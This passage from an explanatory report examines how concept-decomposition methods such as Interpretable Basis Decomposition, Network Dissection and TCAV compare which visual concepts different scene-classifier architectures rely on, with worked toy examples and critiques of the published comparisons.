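# Which concepts different image classifiers use to recognise the same scene, and whether architectures share strategies

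## What it means for a scene classifier to rely on a concept

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. The people who build a network choose its design and training images, but not the visual evidence it ends up using.

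Suppose a photograph of the inside of a shop shows shelves of shoes, a few boots, price tags and a glass counter. Two networks of different design both correctly label it "shoe shop", but one may have relied mainly on the shoes and the price tags, and the other on the shoes and the counter. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, reported a similar difference among four networks, which all used the shoe as evidence for the class but differed in their other evidence. How much of such a difference comes from the networks themselves, and does a class like "shoe shop" have a canonical explanation, a single right account of how to recognise it?

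### Scene classes and the networks that recognise them

A scene class is a kind of place, such as a bedroom, a ski resort or a shoe shop. *Places* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2018) describes the large photograph collection used for most of the scene networks discussed here. Its classes come from an earlier project, whose team searched dictionary terms for words that name a place one can be in or go to. *Places* covers only spaces that a human body fits into, which include closets and showers.

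Objects have a tighter build than scenes. The parts of a shoe sit in a nearly fixed arrangement, whereas the bed, lamp and side table of a bedroom can stand in many positions, and the same lamp would do for a living room. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, drew this contrast and then measured how much of a scene one network needed. They started from correctly classified photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They deleted the outlined regions one at a time, always the one whose loss lowered the correct score least, until the label went wrong. The smallest images that still passed as bedrooms contained the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Art galleries kept paintings in 81% of cases and bookstores kept a bookcase in 96%. So the bed comes close to being indispensable for that network, but roughly one bedroom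 in eight reached its smallest recognisable form without one. (The procedure finds one sufficient remnant per photograph. A different order of deletion might have left a different one.)

People can also often recognise a scene from a single object. Wiesmann and Võ (2023), in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, showed 64 participants one object cut out of a photograph, on a plain grey background, and asked which of 16 scene classes it came from. Participants were right 73.3% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. This fits an older view, which Wiesmann and Võ trace to the psychologist Friedman, that certain objects are sufficient but not necessary to identify a scene. *Statistics of high-level scene context* defines an object's diagnosticity as p(scene | object), the probability of the scene class given that the object is present. A toilet is highly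 diagnostic of a bathroom. Chairs are common in dining rooms but hardly diagnostic of them, because offices and conference rooms have chairs too. Shoes are presumably somewhere in between for a shoe shop, since they also turn up in closets, so a network could also use the counter or the price tags.

The standard training set is Places365, a subset of the Places collection with 365 scene classes. It has 1,803,460 training photographs, plus 50 validation and 900 test photographs per class. Four architectures will come up repeatedly. An architecture is the design of a network, as distinct from any one trained copy.

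- AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every input number feeds every output number.
- VGG16 is deeper, with thirteen convolutional layers before its three fully connected ones.
- ResNet adds shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers around the block and add it to the output, which makes it practical to train 50 or 152 layers.
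- A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, layer by layer, updates the numbers for each patch with a weighted mix of the numbers for the others.

AlexNet, VGG16 and a 152-layer ResNet are about equally accurate on the Places365 validation photographs. Zhou and colleagues report that the top label was correct 53.2% of the time for AlexNet, 55.2% for VGG16 and 54.7% for the ResNet. Some of the labels counted as wrong are reasonable, because one photograph can fit several place names and the dataset records only one. We can't tell from these figures whether the architectures use different evidence.

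### From photograph to score

Each layer of a network turns the photograph into a new set of numbers. Late in a convolutional network these form a coarse grid laid over the image, with a list of numbers at every position, one number for each learned filter, or unit. The list is the activation at that position. Averaging over the grid gives one activation, **a**, for the whole image. The last layer stores a list of the same length for each class *k*, the class weight vector **w**ₖ, and computes the score

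score for class *k* = **w**ₖ · **a** + *b*ₖ,

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up" and *b*ₖ is a constant. The class with the highest score supplies the label.

Suppose there are three units instead of the usual hundreds, and the shop photograph has the activation (2, 1, 3). If the weights for "shoe shop" are (1.5, 0, 0.5) and the constant is −0.5, that class scores 3 + 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4. If the weights for "bookstore" are (0.5, 1, 0.2) and the constant is 0, that class scores 1 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.6. The network returns "shoe shop" because it has the higher score.

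Two networks can't be usefully compared by matching their activations by unit number. The lists of activations often differ in length. The last convolutional layer, for instance, has 256 units in AlexNet and 512 in VGG16. Even when the lengths match, units with the same number may have different roles, because training doesn't fix the order of the units. Swapping the first and third units in the example, in both the activations and the weights, gives 1.5 + 0 + 3 − 0.5, which is still 4.

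Rotating a layer's activations and the weights applied to them, like reordering its units, leaves the network's scores unchanged. If **Q** is a rotation, which mixes all the coordinates with one another, then (**Qw**) · (**Qa**) = **w** · **a**. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, counted the distinct visual concepts that matched single units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. A random rotation cut the count by 80%. When they retrained the upper layers, accuracy was 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with unrotated ones. Single units in a trained network therefore match more distinct concepts than random directions do, but the task does not require that alignment. Knowing what a unit detects in one network also gives no information about the unit with the same number in another.

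Concepts avoid this problem. A concept is a visual property used as a unit of explanation, such as "shoe", "price tag", "wood" or "red". Researchers either name the concepts in advance or extract recurring patterns from a network's own activations. With named concepts, they can pass the same labelled photographs through both networks, find the direction in each network's activation space that corresponds to "shoe", and measure how much that direction matters for "shoe shop". One way to do this is to write the class weight vector as a sum of such directions. Researchers still can't compare the directions themselves across networks, but they can compare the results for each named concept. Broden, the labelled dataset that Zhou and colleagues assembled for their dissection, covers 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. This kind of comparison misses any concept that isn't on the list,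 and Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example.

### Present, readable and relied upon

"The network uses price tags" can mean three claims of very different strength, and much of the trouble in this subject comes from confusing them.

The claim that price tags are present is about the photograph, and a person can settle it by outlining them, without using a network.

Price tags are readable from a classifier's activations if some simple formula, given the activation alone, can tell images with price tags from images without. Researchers call such a formula a probe or decoder. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) shows that a successful probe does not prove that a network uses the concept. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on artificial pictures (single shapes, not scenes) to report one property out of shape, texture and colour,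 while the other two varied independently of the correct answer. A linear decoder could still recover the irrelevant properties from the upper layers above chance, though mostly less well than before training. Colour was perfectly readable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer before training, when the network had learnt nothing about the task, so that readability could not reflect a strategy for solving it.

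Even if the middle unit in the toy score tracked price tags perfectly, the score would stay at 4 with or without them, because that unit's weight for "shoe shop" is 0. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) builds a complete network with this pattern. The network takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, and computes *i* + *j* in one hidden unit, *i* + *j* + *k* in a second and *k* in a third. The output layer gives weight only to the second, so the first has no effect on the output, even though a probe can read *i* + *j* off it without error. In work on language models, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) similarly found that networks encode properties of sentences that their task does not need.

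The strongest claim is that the network relies on price tags. It means that changing the evidence for price tags would change the class score, so testing it requires an intervention. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) intervened on a VGG16 trained on Places365. They forced chosen units in the last convolutional layer to output zero and measured how well the network still told one class from all the others. For "ski resort", the four units that mattered most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four, out of 512, lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while switching off the other 492 instead lowered it to 77.7%.

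Removing the top 20 units for the ski resort class lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) explains that, with equally many test images per class, the overall drop is the average of the drops for the separate classes, so a unit can be vital to one class and still have almost no effect on overall accuracy.

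This is good evidence that the network relies on those units, but somewhat weaker evidence that it relies on snow. Bau and colleagues named each unit after the concept whose outlines best overlapped the regions where the unit was most active, so a unit labelled "snow" may also respond to other things. This possible mismatch between a direction in activation space and its label matters for every method that uses named concepts.

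In the toy example, raising the middle unit from 1 to 3 leaves the "shoe shop" score at 4 but increases the "bookstore" score to 4.6, which changes the label to "bookstore". So a concept can change a network's answer through a rival class, even if the network doesn't rely on that concept for the original class. In the rest of this report, a network's strategy for a class means the set of concepts it relies on for the class score, together with their weights and how they combine.

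### What a heatmap leaves out

Heatmaps are the most familiar way to show a network's evidence. They colour the parts of a photograph that raised the score. For a network that averages its grid before the last layer, the class score is the average of **w**ₖ · **A**ₚ over all positions, plus the constant, where **A**ₚ is the activation at position *p*. A class activation map plots **w**ₖ · **A**ₚ at each position.

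The value at each point on that map is a sum over every unit. For example, one network's total of 4 at a spot on the shelf might consist of 3 from "shoe" and 1 from "price tag", while another's consists of 1 from "shoe" and 3 from "glass". Both maps would show 4 there. Bau and colleagues distinguish between where a network looks and what it looks for, and the summing removes the information about what it looks for. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, paid raters compared explanations of the same decision by an 18-layer and a 50-layer ResNet. One rater, given only heatmaps, judged the two equally reasonable because they reached the "Same result via the same focus". The networks may well have focused on the same regions, but the heatmaps could not show whether they used the same concepts.

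### Explaining a class and explaining one prediction

The class weight vector for "shoe shop" is fixed once training ends. An explanation of the class splits that vector into concepts and gives each one a coefficient, which is the same for every photograph. An explanation of one prediction also multiplies by the activation for that photograph, which gives each concept's contribution to the score. In the toy example, the first unit has weight 1.5 and activation 2, so it contributes 3. "Boot" could have a large coefficient for "shoe shop" but contribute almost nothing to the score for a picture of a shop that sells only sandals.

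Evidence about how a classifier labelled one photograph does not show how it recognises the class in general, or vice versa. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which VGG16 correctly labelled a photograph "crosswalk", with "airplane" among the concepts that contributed. VGG16 would rely on "airplane" to recognise crosswalks in general if the concept also had a sizeable coefficient for the class. Zhou and colleagues' shoe shop comparison is about coefficients, so it applies to the class.

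A network has a single set of coefficients only if it computes the score as a weighted sum of the activations, as ResNet does. The standard AlexNet and VGG16 have fully connected layers between the activations and the score, so their effective weights change from one photograph to the next. To compare classes, Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced those layers with simple averaging and retrained both networks, so the AlexNet and VGG16 in the shoe shop result are modified versions.

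## How a scene class is decomposed into named concepts

Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the method behind the shoe shop comparison, approximates a class weight vector as a sum of vectors for a few named concepts. Zhou and colleagues first find a direction in the network's activation space for each of several hundred concepts, then pick the few directions that best approximate the vector for one class. "Shoe shop" and "airport" get different concepts because one that helps explain the first is usually irrelevant to the second, and vice versa. The method does not change the network.

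### A vector for each concept

The concepts come from Broden, which pools several collections of photographs in which people outlined and named things. Zhou and colleagues merged the labels so that each one is an English word. A black pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". For the decomposition, they kept only objects and parts and dropped every concept with fewer than 10 images, which left 660 concepts and about 30,000 images. Materials, textures and colours are missing, so if a network recognised saunas mainly by their wood, "wood" could not appear in the explanation, although "bench" could.

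These images are the probe dataset, the labelled images from which researchers build an explanation of a trained network. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports that the choice of probe dataset "profoundly influences" the resulting explanations.

Zhou and colleagues run the probe images through the network and keep the grid of activations from the last convolutional layer. They shrink the human outlines to the size of that grid, which gives a yes-or-no answer at every position to the question of whether it contains, say, a shoe. One position can contain several concepts at once, such as a door and its handle, so they train a separate small classifier for each concept. It takes the activation **a** at a single position and computes

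probability that the concept is there = sigmoid(**v** · **a** + *d*),

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the vector **v** and the constant *d*.

Most positions in most photographs contain no shoe, so a shoe classifier that always output "no" would nearly always be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore fix the training ratio at 20 negative examples for each positive one. They also use five rounds of hard negative mining, which finds the negative examples a classifier is most likely to mistake for positives and trains it further on them. For "boot", these presumably include many shoes.

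The length of **v** depends on the details of this training, which have nothing to do with the scene class. To remove that effect, Zhou and colleagues centre the vector and scale it to length one:

**q** = (**v** − **v̄**) / ‖**v** − **v̄**‖.

The result, **q**, is the concept vector. The paper never defines the mean **v̄**. It could be the average of the entries in that concept's own vector, which fits the notation slightly better. Subtracting it would make the entries of **q** add up to zero, so the concept would no longer respond to an equal increase in all units' activity. It could also be the average vector over all the concepts, and subtracting that would remove whatever the concept classifiers have in common. The two versions give different vectors and, in general, different coefficients, so anyone repeating the comparison would first have to settle which mean to use.

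At this point, the concept vectors show only what can be read from the activations. The next step uses the network's weights for a class.

### Choosing the concepts that make up a class

The decomposition writes the class weight vector as

**w** = *s*₁**q**₁ + *s*₂**q**₂ + … + *s*ₙ**q**ₙ + **r**.

Each **q** is the vector of a chosen concept, and each *s* is its coefficient. The last term, **r**, is the residual, the part of the class weight vector that the chosen concepts don't explain. Once the concepts are fixed, the best coefficients are those that make **r** as short as possible, and ordinary least squares finds them.

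Zhou and colleagues require the coefficients to be positive, because people find the presence of a concept easier to understand than its negation, and they aim to use few concepts. Because the coefficients are positive, evidence against a class is never attributed to a named concept. If a bed in the picture lowers a network's "shoe shop" score, that effect ends up in the residual.

Without these restrictions, the residual would mean very little. An activation in VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 entries, and there are 660 concept vectors. If those vectors span all 512 dimensions, a weighted sum that may use hundreds of concepts and negative coefficients can reproduce any class weight vector exactly. The residual would then be zero for every class, regardless of what the concepts were.

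Finding the best short list is a large search. There are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose seven concepts out of 660, each with its own least-squares problem. Zhou and colleagues instead build the list greedily:

1. Try every concept on its own and keep the one that leaves the shortest residual.
2. Try each of the remaining 659 alongside it, refitting both coefficients each time, and keep the best.
3. Continue in the same way, always refitting all the coefficients.

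If the matrix **C** holds the concept vectors chosen so far, the next concept is the one whose vector **q** gives the smallest ‖**w** − [**C** | **q**]**s**‖ over positive coefficients **s**. Seven rounds take 4,599 fits, which a computer can do quickly. The paper gives no rule for when to stop. Greedy searches of this kind are still in use. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related one to the weights of CLIP, a model that links images with text.

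A greedy search can miss the best answer. Suppose "shoe" is (1, 0, 0), "shelf" is (0, 1, 0) and "shoe rack" is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the class weight vector is (1, 1, 0), which is exactly shoe plus shelf. The search picks "shoe rack" first because it is the single concept closest to that vector. Adding "shoe" or "shelf" next (they tie) still leaves a residual of length 0.45, whereas "shoe" and "shelf" together would have left none.

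### From the class to one photograph

To explain a single prediction, one takes the dot product of every term with the photograph's activation **a**:

score = *s*₁(**q**₁ · **a**) + … + *s*ₙ(**q**ₙ · **a**) + **r** · **a** + *b*.

The term *s*(**q** · **a**) is the contribution of one concept, **r** · **a** is the contribution of the residual, and *b* is the class's constant. A concept with a positive coefficient can still make a negative contribution if the activation points away from the concept's vector.

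When the network averages its grid before the last layer, the same split works at every position. Plotting **q** · **A**ₚ, where **A**ₚ is the activation at position *p*, gives a separate heatmap for each concept. Multiplying each heatmap by its concept's coefficient and adding the results to the residual's map reproduces the class activation map.

The standard AlexNet and VGG16 have no fixed class weight vector at this layer, so Zhou and colleagues decompose a gradient instead. This gradient is the rate at which the class score changes with each unit's activation, averaged over the grid, and decomposing it gives each photograph its own list of concepts.

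The paper opens with a photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden", a garden of bushes clipped into shapes. The contributions to the score were:

| Component | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| hedge | 20.99% |
| palm | 7.57% |
| tail | 6.60% |
| brush | 5.72% |
| sculpture | 5.17% |
| sheep | 4.53% |
| flower | 3.44% |
| residual | 45.97% |

The listed shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Seven named concepts account for 54% of the score. "Hedge" is the largest of these and a sensible one, but the residual is more than twice as large as "hedge". The percentages apply only to this photograph.

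"Tail" and "sheep" are odder, and we can't tell from the numbers why they appear. Some of the bushes may have been clipped into animals, or the "sheep" vector may respond to any rounded, fuzzy shape standing on grass. The latter would be a fault in the label and would tell us little about how the network recognises gardens.

Zhou and colleagues describe such an explanation as faithful to the network because it accounts for the whole score. Seven random vectors with made-up names would also account for the whole score, because the residual always supplies the difference. The evidence that the names mean something therefore has to come from the accuracy of the concept classifiers and from the residual being small.

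The residual is often large. It averaged 65.9% for a scene-trained ResNet-50, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the concepts leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. They add that a bigger dictionary might not fix this, because a network may rely on visual features that match no natural human concept. They don't specify whether the average is a share of the vector's length or of the score, and the two can be quite different.

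### How overlapping concepts displace each other

Related concepts tend to have similar vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, note that the vectors for brown hair and black hair are often far from perpendicular. The same is probably true of "shoe" and "boot". When two vectors are this similar, small differences between networks can determine which concept enters the list.

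An invented example with three units makes this concrete. Let the concept vectors be

- shoe = (1, 0, 0)
- boot = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- price tag = (0, 0, 1).

In this example, networks A and B have the same three concept vectors, each of length one, so that only their class weights differ. The cosine between "shoe" and "boot" is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The class weight vector for "shoe shop" is (3, 2, 1) in network A and (3, 0.9, 1) in network B. Real networks do not share concept vectors, and their class weight vectors are not directly comparable.

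The search stops at two concepts. The table gives the length of the residual for every concept and every pair.

| Concepts used | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| shoe | 2.24 | 1.35 |
| boot | 1.02 | 1.47 |
| price tag | 3.61 | 3.13 |
| shoe and boot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| shoe and price tag | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| boot and price tag | 0.20 | 1.08 |

For network A, "boot" leaves the shortest residual in the first round and "price tag" is the best addition in the second. The explanation is boot 3.6, price tag 1. For network B, "shoe" wins the first round and "price tag" again wins the second, which gives shoe 3, price tag 1. (In both cases the greedy search does find the best pair.)

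The class weight vectors of A and B have a cosine of 0.96, and moving the activation one unit in the "shoe" direction raises the score by exactly 3 in both networks. A's score is therefore just as sensitive to that direction as B's, although "shoe" is missing from A's explanation because "boot" has displaced it. Someone who compared only the two lists would miss this and conclude that A recognises shoe shops by their boots and B by their shoes.

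The difference between the lists is partly real, since one unit in the "boot" direction adds 3.6 to A's score and 2.94 to B's. But the lists exaggerate this modest difference by giving the two networks different leading concepts, and they would do the same for a much smaller difference. If the class weight vector is (3, *y*, 1), "boot" comes first when *y* is above 1 and "shoe" when it is below. Two networks with *y* = 1.01 and *y* = 0.99 would therefore get different leading concepts despite being nearly identical.

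The same problem affects explanations of single photographs. For a photograph with activation (2, 1, 1) in both networks, ignoring the constants, network A's score of 9 splits into 7.92 from "boot", 1 from "price tag" and 0.08 from the residual. Network B's score of 7.9 splits into 6 from "shoe", 1 from "price tag" and 0.9 from the residual. B's residual is 27% as long as its class weight vector but supplies only 11% of this score, so it matters whether a residual percentage refers to vector length or to score.

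When a third concept is allowed, A's explanation becomes boot 3.33, price tag 1 and shoe 0.33, and B's becomes shoe 1.8, boot 1.5 and price tag 1. Both residuals fall to zero, so the unexplained evidence in B came from a concept that the shorter list had left out. The coefficient of "shoe" in B drops from 3 to 1.8, even though the network hasn't changed, because the explanation now assigns to "boot" some of the evidence it had assigned to "shoe".

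So a concept's absence from a short list is weak evidence that the network doesn't rely on it, at least when a closely related concept is on the list. Comparing "footwear" as a group would be safer than comparing "shoe" and "boot" separately, and it would help to know how close the runner-up came to being selected in each round. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), which extracts its concepts without labels, treats everything perpendicular to them as one further component. This makes the split unique once the concepts are fixed, but it doesn't determine which concepts to start from.

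### Labelling single units and testing single directions

Network Dissection, the older method that Zhou and colleagues used to label individual units, needs no concept classifiers. For each unit, they find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across Broden. They compare the regions above that level with the human outlines of every concept and score each match by intersection over union, the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it takes the name of the best-matching concept.

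This threshold is low enough that if a unit's marked regions and the outlines of snow each cover 100 squares, they need to share only eight to pass (8/192 = 0.042). Zhou and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of units that qualify but leave the ranking of networks stable.

Explaining a prediction with labelled units is a special case of the decomposition in which each concept vector represents a single unit, such as (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). These vectors are perpendicular, so one unit can't displace another as "boot" displaced "shoe". But a concept that the network encodes across several units may not match any one of them well enough to appear.

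Zhou and colleagues had paid raters compare the explanations, collecting 200 judgements for each network and pair of methods. On average, the raters found the decomposition more reasonable than labelled units or a single heatmap. They saw only the explanations and could not check them against the network, so the test measured how convincing the explanations looked.

Kim and colleagues use Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which tests one concept at a time. The user collects example images of a concept, as few as 30 in some of their experiments, and random images for contrast, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that TCAV follows the same procedure as Interpretable Basis Decomposition,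 except that it works at any layer and uses the vector differently.

TCAV measures how fast the class score rises as the activation moves in the concept's direction. This rate is the dot product of the score's gradient with the concept vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which this rate is positive. For object classes, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

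Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a concept vector, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random images. They accept a concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5. Interpretable Basis Decomposition has no comparable built-in test.

At the last layer of a network that scores with a weighted sum, the gradient is the class weight vector. The rate is then **w** · **q** for every photograph, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 (leaving aside a rate of exactly zero). In the invented example, the rate for "shoe" is 3 in both networks, and the rate for "boot" is 3.6 in network A and 2.94 in the other. Both concepts get a TCAV score of 1 in both networks, so neither hides the other. But the rates can't be added. In network A, "shoe" and "boot" would total 6.6, which counts their shared direction twice. The decomposition divides the credit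 between them, though it sometimes gives nearly all of it to one.

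## What the comparison of four scene networks found

Zhou and colleagues applied the decomposition to AlexNet, VGG16, and two ResNets with 18 and 50 layers (ResNet18 and ResNet50), all trained on Places365. For "shoe shop", "shoe" was a key concept in all four networks. VGG16 also gave weight to "boot" and "price tag", and AlexNet to "glass" and "check-in desk". Zhou and colleagues name no further concepts for the two ResNets in the paper's text.

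The diagram behind this result covers only one other class of the 365, "dining hall", which the text doesn't discuss. It shows each coefficient as the thickness of a line, so readers can see roughly which concepts matter most but can't calculate how much two networks differ. A companion diagram for ResNet18 alone shows several classes that include "cliff", each with a different coefficient. Two networks could likewise use the same concepts for a class but weight them very differently.

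Four separately fitted decompositions are unlikely to agree on "shoe" by chance when there are 660 possible concepts. The agreement is also unsurprising, since shoes distinguish a shoe shop from other shops.

The disagreements are harder to interpret. "Boot" overlaps with "shoe", so it may appear in one list and not another because of a small difference in weights. Shoe shops don't usually have check-in desks, so "check-in desk" presumably stands for some kind of counter. "Glass" is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues kept only objects and parts in their dictionary, so the label doesn't mean the material, and the classifier may have learnt it from drinking glasses. "Price tag" looks like the clearest difference between VGG16 and AlexNet because it resembles none of the other concepts, but it could still come from the measurement.

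### Unequal concept classifiers

The concept classifiers worked better in the two ResNets than in AlexNet or VGG16. Zhou and colleagues tested them on held-out labelled images and measured their mean average precision (mAP), which was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50. Average precision measures how well a classifier's output ranks the test cases for one concept. It is 1 if every case with the concept ranks above every case without it, and mAP is the average over concepts.

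A poor concept classifier can change which concepts appear in an explanation. Suppose two identical networks have the class weight vector (3, 0, 1) for "shoe shop". In both, "shoe" is (1, 0, 0), "glass" is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the true price tag direction is (0, 0, 1). The price tag classifier learns the true direction in the first network, but poor training gives (0, 0.8, 0.6) in the second.

The search picks "shoe" first in both copies, which leaves a residual of length 1. In the first copy, adding "price tag" reduces the residual to zero. In the second, adding "price tag" would reduce it to 0.8 and adding "glass" would reduce it to 0.6, so the search picks "glass". The networks are the same, but the explanation is shoe 3 and price tag 1 for the first copy, and shoe 3 and glass 0.8 for the second.

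Some of the gap in mAP may reflect a real difference between the networks rather than measurement error. AlexNet may encode many concepts less distinctly than ResNet50 does, in which case more careful training would not bring its classifiers up to 0.8. If price tags were barely separable in AlexNet's activations, its last layer could hardly use them as separate evidence. The averages cover all the concepts together, so they can't show which explanation is right for "price tag".

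### Explanations of single photographs

Zhou and colleagues also compared how much concepts contributed to individual predictions. They selected three photographs that VGG16 and ResNet18 both labelled correctly. In two of them, VGG16's explanation included a concept that didn't fit the scene. "Airplane" was among the concepts for the crosswalk, and "sofa" contributed to the label "market". ResNet18's concepts were more relevant to the scenes, and they suggest that VGG16 may sometimes choose the correct label for the wrong reasons.

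Another possible explanation for the crosswalk is that the "airplane" vector also responds to things that often surround airplanes. Places365 has classes for runways and airfields, and runways, like crosswalks, have white lines painted on tarmac. If the vector picked up those lines, VGG16 was using a relevant feature that had been mislabelled as "airplane". Detectors like this can also be imprecise. Bau and colleagues found that one unit in their VGG16 that matched airplanes could separate the airplane classes of ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, from its other classes with 85.6% accuracy, which is well above the 50% expected from guessing but still leaves many mistakes.

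In another example, both networks misclassified a photograph of a recreation room with playing cards spread over a table. ResNet18 labelled it "art school", with "hand", "paper" and "drawing" as the leading concepts. VGG16 labelled it "cafeteria", with "table", "chair" and "map". The explanations seem quite informative here, since paper and drawings fit an art school and tables and chairs fit a cafeteria. The networks probably mistook the cards for drawings and maps respectively.

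The photographs are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't report how often VGG16's explanations contain an irrelevant concept. The explanations for VGG16 also had to be calculated from gradients instead of the fixed class weights used for the other network. The crosswalk example therefore apparently uses the standard VGG16, while the shoe shop example uses the modified one, so a reader can't combine the two results into one account of VGG16.

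### What the raters judged

Zhou and colleagues also asked paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the explanations. Raters saw two explanations of the same label for the same photograph, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated which robot was more reasonable on a five-point scale. Each explanation had up to four heatmaps, reduced to masks over the top 20% of pixels, and each heatmap could be labelled with a concept name.

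In the comparison of explanation methods, at least 40 workers supplied the 200 judgements for each network and pair of methods. A second experiment kept the method fixed and compared ResNet50 with each of the other networks. The paper does not give separate numbers of judgements and workers for that experiment. With the decomposition, raters found ResNet50 more reasonable than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, while class activation maps made the networks look more alike.

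The experiment included a mirrored ResNet50, with every filter flipped left to right, and raters mostly judged it equal to the original. For any photograph, the mirrored network computes what the original would compute for the mirror image, so the two are practically the same network. The result is a useful check that raters didn't invent differences, but it doesn't show how they would have judged a second ResNet50 trained from a different random seed.

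Raters could have preferred ResNet50's explanations even if all four networks had used the same strategy, because ResNet50 had the best concept classifiers. The raters could only judge whether the named things were in the photograph and belonged in that kind of place, so their preference does not show that ResNet50 recognises scenes by more sensible evidence than the other three. One rater, comparing ResNet18 and ResNet50 on a ship's galley, wrote that both had found the stove but that ResNet50 was "much closer on identifying 'door' objects", which describes how accurately a concept classifier located doors.

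An accurate explanation can also look absurd. If VGG16 did rely on airplanes to recognise crosswalks, an explanation that mentioned airplanes would be accurate, and raters would be right to find the robot unreasonable. Replacing "airplane" with "road" would have pleased them more but made the explanation false. The rating task involved no intervention on the networks, so it couldn't test which concepts they relied on.

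The concept names may not have contributed much to the preference. Zhou and colleagues report that their method was similar to or only marginally better than Grad-CAM at revealing which network was deeper. Grad-CAM, the gradient-based version of a class activation map, produces a single heatmap without names.

### One copy of each network, two of them modified

The paper mentions no repeated training runs, so it apparently compared only one trained copy of each architecture. The "price tag" concept in VGG16 could come from the architecture or just from that copy. All four networks are convolutional, so the comparison doesn't cover vision transformers.

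Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers in AlexNet and VGG16, which makes the four networks easier to compare but could change the strategies under study. Fully connected layers can compute combinations, such as a score that rises only when shoes and shelves appear together. After the change, the last layer can only add up evidence, and the networks are retrained under that restriction. The shoe shop result therefore shows what AlexNet's and VGG16's convolutional layers can support, but the standard versions may weigh the same evidence differently.

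The paper introduces ResNet50's mean residual of 65.9% as a measure of the residual's "magnitude", so the figure is probably a share of the class weight vector's length. If so, the concepts account for 57% of the vector's squared length (1 − 0.659² = 0.57). If the figure is instead a share of the score, the concepts account for 34% of the score.

ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, and 660 concept vectors can span at most 660 of those dimensions. A class weight vector pointing in a random direction would keep a residual of about 82% of its length, even if the explanation used every concept and allowed negative coefficients. So if the 65.9% residual is a share of length, a short list of positive concepts did much better than chance. In AlexNet and VGG16, with 256 and 512 units, the same dictionary could in principle leave no residual. Because layer size affects the residual,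 a larger residual in ResNet50 would not by itself mean a more unusual strategy. The paper gives no mean residual for the other three networks.

Repeating the comparison would take some work. CSAILVision's public *IBD* code lets users load their own network and train the concept vectors, but its instructions list only one trained set, for ResNet18 on Places365.

### Counting detectors in each architecture

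Labelled units provide a second way to compare architectures, without any decomposition. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts both single channels and directions in activation space as "units", because each assigns one number to an input. It therefore treats the label on a channel and the label on a concept vector the same way, and either can be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues' Network Dissection study counted the distinct concepts that units in the last convolutional layer matched. Of five convolutional designs, ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The counts for objects alone come from *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and Torralba), which compared AlexNet with a ResNet that apparently had 152 layers, using networks trained on scenes (Places) and on object classes (ImageNet).

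| Network and training set | Units that detect an object | Distinct objects detected |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, scenes | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet, scenes | 774 | 84 |
| AlexNet, object classes | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet, object classes | 858 | 75 |

The scene-trained ResNet had almost ten times as many object detectors as AlexNet, but they covered only about twice as many distinct objects. It averaged nine detectors per object, against two in AlexNet. The most common detector was for water in AlexNet and for airplanes in the ResNet.

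Layer width probably explains part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues replaced an AlexNet's fully connected layers with averaging and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy on Places365 barely changed, but the layer matched many more distinct concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of concepts. When they divided the number of distinct concepts by the number of units to adjust for width, VGG ranked first instead of ResNet. Three AlexNets trained from new random starts had similar counts, so at least the AlexNet count doesn't depend much on the run.

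A larger vocabulary doesn't imply a different strategy, though, because the counts don't link objects to classes. For example, a network may have a water detector that it never uses to recognise "shoe shop".

### Removing units from scene networks

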